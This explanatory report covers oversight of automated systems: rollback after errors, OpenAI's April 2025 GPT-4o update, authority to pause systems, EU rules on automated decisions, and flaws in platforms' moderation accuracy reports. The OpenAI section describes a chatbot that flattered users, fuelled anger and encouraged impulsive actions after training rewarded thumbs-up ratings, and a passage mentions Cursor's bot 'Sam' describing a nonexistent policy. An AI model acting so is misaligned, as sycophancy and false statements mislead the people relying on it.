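Stopping the system doesn't correct its earlier mistakes. For example, removing a wrongly banned image from a matching bank doesn't restore the posts already taken down. Staff first have to find the affected outputs, which is much easier if the company records the model, instructions and policy version behind each one. Pinterest keeps such records for its grader's labels. The clothing shop could rerun the affected conversations through the corrected chatbot and have an employee check any answers that change before contacting the customers.

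### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

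One of the changes rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

The ChatGPT update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Four employees told the New York Times that these users were also more likely to return each day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI put the favourable results ahead of the team's unease and released the update.

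OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained about the model's flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Engineers changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem, then began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users were exposed for up to five days, including nearly two after the decision. Because engineers could edit the instructions quickly, the update did less harm after the decision than it would have otherwise.

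The restored version was also sycophantic, though apparently less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to restore an even older version because that would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company that plans to rely on rollback needs to know that the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than expert unease, then acted within days when the complaints became public. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. People tend to reward flattery, so the fault made the numbers look better, just as a false health claim can improve an ad's click rate. Experiment guardrails wouldn't have helped either unless one of them measured sycophancy.

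This is one case, and it became well known because the testers were right, so it doesn't show how often such unease is mistaken. A company could find out by recording testers' concerns before each release and checking later which ones proved justified. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when user tests look good, and is adding tests for sycophancy.

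The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

### Who can stop a profitable system

The employee who receives the alarm needs authority to pause the system without asking the people who earn money from it. An unnecessary pause interrupts service for an hour or two, while leaving a faulty system running until a manager wakes up can do much more harm. Restarting is less urgent, so the company can require a second person to approve it.

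Some software teams agree in advance when to stop releasing changes by setting an error budget, the number of failures they will tolerate over a period. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has used up its budget for the past four weeks halts nearly all changes and releases. The policy describes this as permission to focus on reliability, not as a punishment.

The chatbot's owner could set a budget of 4% bad replies over four weeks, or 112,000. The normal rate of 3% would use 84,000, leaving 28,000. If the rate rose by one percentage point, the extra errors would use up the remainder in 28 days. If it rose by ten points, they would do so in less than three. But halting releases only prevents new faults, so someone also needs the power to switch the chatbot off if the current version is giving customers wrong answers.

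Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends that the reliability target belong to someone who can trade it off against new features, usually the product manager in a large organisation. That person may also have sales targets, so someone else should enforce the reliability target. Google Cloud describes a policy in which reliability engineers first ask the product's developers for help. If the 30-day error budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, the engineers block releases themselves.

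Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers shows what can happen without such independence. The company calculated that scams and other banned ads brought in about 19% of its advertising revenue from China, or more than $3 billion a year, according to a Reuters investigation reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to an internal document, Meta then asked the team to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

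Meta's spokesman said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. Even if so, Meta had measured the problem and found ways to reduce it, but the team using them couldn't prevent its own closure. A company can make such decisions easier to challenge by requiring anyone who overrules a halt or ends a safeguard to record the reason, the expected harm, and a review date.

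## What does the law require, and what can outsiders verify?

EU law requires companies to explain many automated decisions, let people challenge them, and publish figures on how well their systems work. It doesn't require a person to approve each removal, ad or chatbot reply. Outsiders can compare the published figures, but they rarely see the posts behind them, so they usually can't tell whether the decisions were right.

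### Platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It places the heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Report each year on automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate | Online intermediaries, except small firms |
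| 17 | Give users reasons for a restriction, and say whether software found the content or made the decision | Services that host users' content |
| 20 | Handle complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | Very large services |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | Very large services |
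| 42 | Report every six months, with accuracy indicators for each official EU language | Very large services |

Under Article 17, the woman who posted the photo of her sleeping colleague should learn whether software decided to remove it. If she complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". But the article doesn't specify what the staff must read, so a platform whose employees confirm a model's rejections every few seconds might technically comply.

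The first decision can be fully automated. Advertisers also receive reasons when a platform removes their ads. A clothing shop's support chatbot falls outside most of these duties because the shop isn't hosting other people's content. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The duties on audits and accuracy indicators therefore now apply to at least one widely used chatbot.

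### Automated decisions with serious effects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about a small group of decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone using their personal data, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law allows it with suitable safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

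Removing one dance video would rarely affect anyone that seriously, but disabling an account that someone's business depends on might. If one of the exceptions applies, an employee doesn't have to get involved unless the owner asks. Otherwise, an employee has to take a real part in the decision before it takes effect, which is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring prior approval.

An employee's signature may not be enough to exempt a decision from EU rules on automated decisions. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. A company whose staff nearly always follow a model's recommendation to close accounts could face the same argument.

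### What the AI Act covers

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These include AI used in certain regulated products and for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. The list doesn't include content moderation, ordinary advertising or customer support, so the requirement doesn't cover most of the systems described here.

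Each business has exceptions. Software that targets job advertisements and software meant to influence how people vote are both on the high-risk list. A bank's chatbot could be high-risk if it assessed whether customers qualified for a loan, but not if it only told them their card had been posted.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

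These duties have not yet taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Cursor's "Sam", which signed its emails with a human name, would probably have needed a label, but customers couldn't have known from the label that the policy Sam described didn't exist.

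### Reaching a person, and rules outside the EU

No general EU rule lets the coat customer insist on talking to an employee. Since June 2026, people buying financial services online have had a right to human intervention if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. The right applies before they sign the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act also requires online intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.

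Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR's Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can use software alone to make significant decisions in more cases, provided they tell the people affected, hear their objections and offer human intervention on request. The rules remain tighter for sensitive data, such as health records. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to have a complaints procedure, but people in Britain have no general right to reach a human agent.

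The United States has no general federal right of this kind either. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let callers ask for a transfer to a person in the United States. California bans companies from misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something.

Older consumer law can be more demanding than the new AI rules. American advertisers must have evidence for a health claim before an ad runs, whether a person or a model wrote it. EU law bans misleading ads and lets authorities require proof of a factual claim. The shoe shop therefore can't defend its headline about injuries by saying nobody had read it. A company may also have to compensate a customer misled by its chatbot, as Air Canada did.

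### The first comparable reports

Platforms describe their moderation to the public by sending each statement of reasons to a European Commission database and by publishing summary reports. Since July 2025 the summary reports have had to use a common machine-readable template. The first reports to use it appeared in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that the reports and the database now use matching categories, so anyone can check one against the other.

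In May 2026 Trujillo and colleagues compared what eight social media platforms reported about their moderation with what they submitted to the database, using 630 million statements of reasons. They found discrepancies for every platform. YouTube reported 30 million actions it had taken against users' content on its own initiative, but the database contained about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, yet dated nearly all of them to the day the content appeared, which the researchers considered implausible.

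The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". TikTok's median delay was almost 18 days and X's was 31, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs the same day.

The platforms also file many decisions under vague headings. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), an analysis by a Danish government centre, the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that they put about 240 million decisions in "other" categories, including 91% of Snapchat's and 70% of Facebook's. The centre considers the common template a step forward but concludes that errors and gaps still prevent real transparency.

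A correct figure can mislead readers who don't know what it counts. Trusted flaggers, which are organisations that national regulators recognise as experts at finding illegal content, sent Facebook about 2,200 notices in the half-year. Facebook reported 1,116 actions in response, or about one for every two notices. But a notice can list many posts, and the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculates that Facebook took three actions for every 100 items reported.

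Software made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The share was 99% for spam but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement, so people still decided most of the cases that depend on context.

### Why Facebook's accuracy of 1.00 says little

The new reports include accuracy, precision and recall for automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone, and recall is the share of violations the system catches. Trujillo and colleagues list Facebook's accuracy as 1.00, after rounding, and its recall as 0.52. Violations are so rare that the system can miss nearly half of them and still be right almost every time.

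Suppose users publish a million posts and 1,000 break a rule. The table compares a system that has Facebook's reported precision and recall to one that never removes anything.

| | Facebook's reported rates | Remove nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 520 | 0 |
| Violations missed | 480 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 22 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.95% | 99.90% |
| Recall | 52% | 0% |

Both accuracy figures round to 1.00 because the harmless posts that either system leaves alone count as correct decisions, and these far outnumber all other decisions.

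For users' content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 but a recall of 0.0015, meaning that the system caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. For ads, its recall was 0.9996.

Accuracy, precision and recall together reveal what share of the tested items broke a rule, if they all describe the same items:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

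The last column below applies this formula to the platforms' figures, with ranges where rounding matters.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
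| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 95–98% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |

The platforms evidently measured very different sets of content. Facebook's figures are consistent with a set of mostly harmless posts. TikTok's are consistent with a set in which nearly everything broke a rule, such as videos that someone had already flagged or removed. YouTube's ad figures also seem to come from a set full of violations, so they don't show that YouTube handles ads hundreds of times better than videos and comments.

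YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content, which can hardly be the share of violations that its software caught. If software took all 30 million of the actions YouTube reported, at the stated precision, that recall would imply about 17 billion violations in six months, or 36 for every active account in the EU. YouTube may have made a mistake or used another definition, perhaps one that counts violations its software left for human reviewers as missed. The reported accuracy of 0.9892 doesn't help to determine which, because a system that removed nothing would get the same score.

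Snapchat reported precision of 94%, recall of 95% and accuracy of 84%, but these figures can't all describe the same posts. At that precision, wrongful removals can make up at most 6% of all decisions, and at that recall, missed violations can make up at most 5%. Accuracy should therefore be at least 89%.

Averages can also hide poor performance in smaller languages. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Even for Facebook and Instagram, it is unclear who checked the decisions, because the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that the two platforms together had one moderator who spoke Maltese and two who spoke Latvian.

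### TikTok's 2.5 million mistakes

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review, according to the trade site Social Media Today. TikTok says 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". Those figures imply about 105 million automated removals and 2.5 million mistakes, or nearly 14,000 a day.

This estimate covers only removals. TikTok took 259 million actions on its own initiative in the same period, many of which made posts less visible rather than removing them. If 2.4% of those actions were wrong, TikTok made about 6.2 million mistakes.

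Outsiders also can't learn much from TikTok's figures about what it missed. Its reported recall, 93.8%, is the same as the share of removals it made automatically. TikTok may therefore have counted only violations that it eventually removed, in which case a harmful video that nobody found wouldn't lower its reported recall.

Comparisons with earlier reports are unreliable. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%. Removals quadrupled in the next report, while the number of EU users rose by about 5%. The common template took effect between the two periods, so the company probably changed what it counted.

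The reports for the first half of 2026 show more automation but don't establish how often the systems err. TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them automatically, Social Media Today reports. If 97.6% of the automated removals were still correct, about 2.3 million were mistakes. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in its October 2024 report. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March to 5,900, according to Social Media Today.

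Meta's reports give different figures for Instagram's precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at just over 87% worldwide for that quarter, while its EU report for the second half of the year put it at 97%. Both may be right, because the EU figure covers automated moderation and the worldwide one covers all removals. Meta says the worldwide figure had risen to around 92% by mid-2026, which is still well below the EU figure. A reader who saw only the EU report would expect far fewer mistakes than Instagram's users experience worldwide.

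On 2 December 2026 the European Commission met platforms and national regulators to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the reports and the database. The platforms said they were willing to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible, according to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Should the law require better measurements?

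Max Davy is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety data at Canva. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, he distinguishes operational metrics, such as removals and appeals, which count what a platform did, from evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, which require someone to judge whether it was right.

Davy gives the example of Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity, which roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more harmless posts. Since many people never appeal, nobody outside Meta could work out how many harmless posts it had removed. They could have done so with a precision figure for each quarter.

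Precision also shows how far a platform restricts legitimate speech, and recall shows how well it protects people from harmful posts. Davy therefore thinks both belong in a law meant to protect users' rights. Unlike criminologists trying to estimate unreported crime, platforms have records of everything that happens on their services, so they can measure both by drawing a sample.

The law took a different course partly because of how the Commission prepared it. The Commission's 2020 questionnaire asked companies which figures they already published, and the final list of requirements closely resembles the options in the questionnaire, except for Article 15's accuracy indicators. Davy considers these indicators too narrow because they cover only automated systems, and says the figures published under the article so far have been essentially meaningless.

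In 2019, before the law existed, a group of independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that the company publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate such measurements. Trained reviewers do often disagree about the same post, but Davy points out that Facebook already used these measurements internally.

A platform could publish how often expert reviewers disagree, along with its precision figure. Suppose three experts independently check 1,000 removals. They all agree that 900 were right and 40 were wrong, but they disagree about the other 60. The platform could report that precision is between 90% and 96%, depending on how it counts the disputed cases. If the disputed share rose from 6% to 15% after a policy change, readers would also learn that the new policy was harder to apply.

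Meta began publishing worldwide precision figures in December 2025, which weakens its own earlier objection. The common EU template now also requires precision and recall for automated systems, so the complaint that platforms don't publish them is partly out of date.

The results so far suggest that, besides a named metric, platforms need common rules about which posts they test, who labels them and how to count disputed cases. Without such rules, they can report figures as different as YouTube's and TikTok's under the same heading. Writing the rules into the Act itself would be a problem because, as Davy notes, data scientists have to revise metrics as they discover flaws, while legislation changes slowly. Technical standards that the Commission could update would work better, but Davy finds no direct way under the Act to change what the basic reports must measure. Davy instead suggests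 pressing the largest platforms to include evaluation metrics in their yearly risk reports.

### What auditors and researchers can add

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give its auditors access to relevant data and premises, including internal data that the public never sees. The auditors must be independent, although the platform pays them. The platform must publish the audit report and its response to the auditors' recommendations within three months of receiving the report, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

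Not every platform under the audit duty had published a report by December 2025. Temu, an online marketplace, and XNXX, a pornography site, both came under the duty in 2024 but hadn't published one by then, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026).

An audit can expose a disagreement between a platform and its auditor without resolving it, and only a regulator can impose a penalty. Pornhub has again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push them to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

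Auditors mainly assess whether a company has met its legal duties. Scott and Jahangir note that the audits and risk reports don't establish whether platforms keep users safe. For example, TikTok states in its latest risk report that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but not how many AI-generated videos it failed to label. An auditor could estimate that number by having experts examine a random sample of unlabelled videos.

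Outside researchers could do similar work. The public database contains only details about each decision, such as its date and legal basis, and doesn't identify the post. But Article 40 lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study serious risks and how well a platform manages them. Researchers who meet certain conditions can also use data that is already public, such as how often a post was shared. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to this public data.

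Approved researchers could test TikTok's 97.6% figure if they obtained the removed posts. With a random sample of 2,000 reliably labeled automated removals, they could estimate the error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. TikTok shouldn't choose the sample, so the researchers could pick statements of reasons at random from the Commission's database and ask TikTok for the matching posts, if it had kept them. They would still miss any decision that TikTok never sent to the database, which contains about 90 million fewer of TikTok's own-initiative actions than the company's report does.
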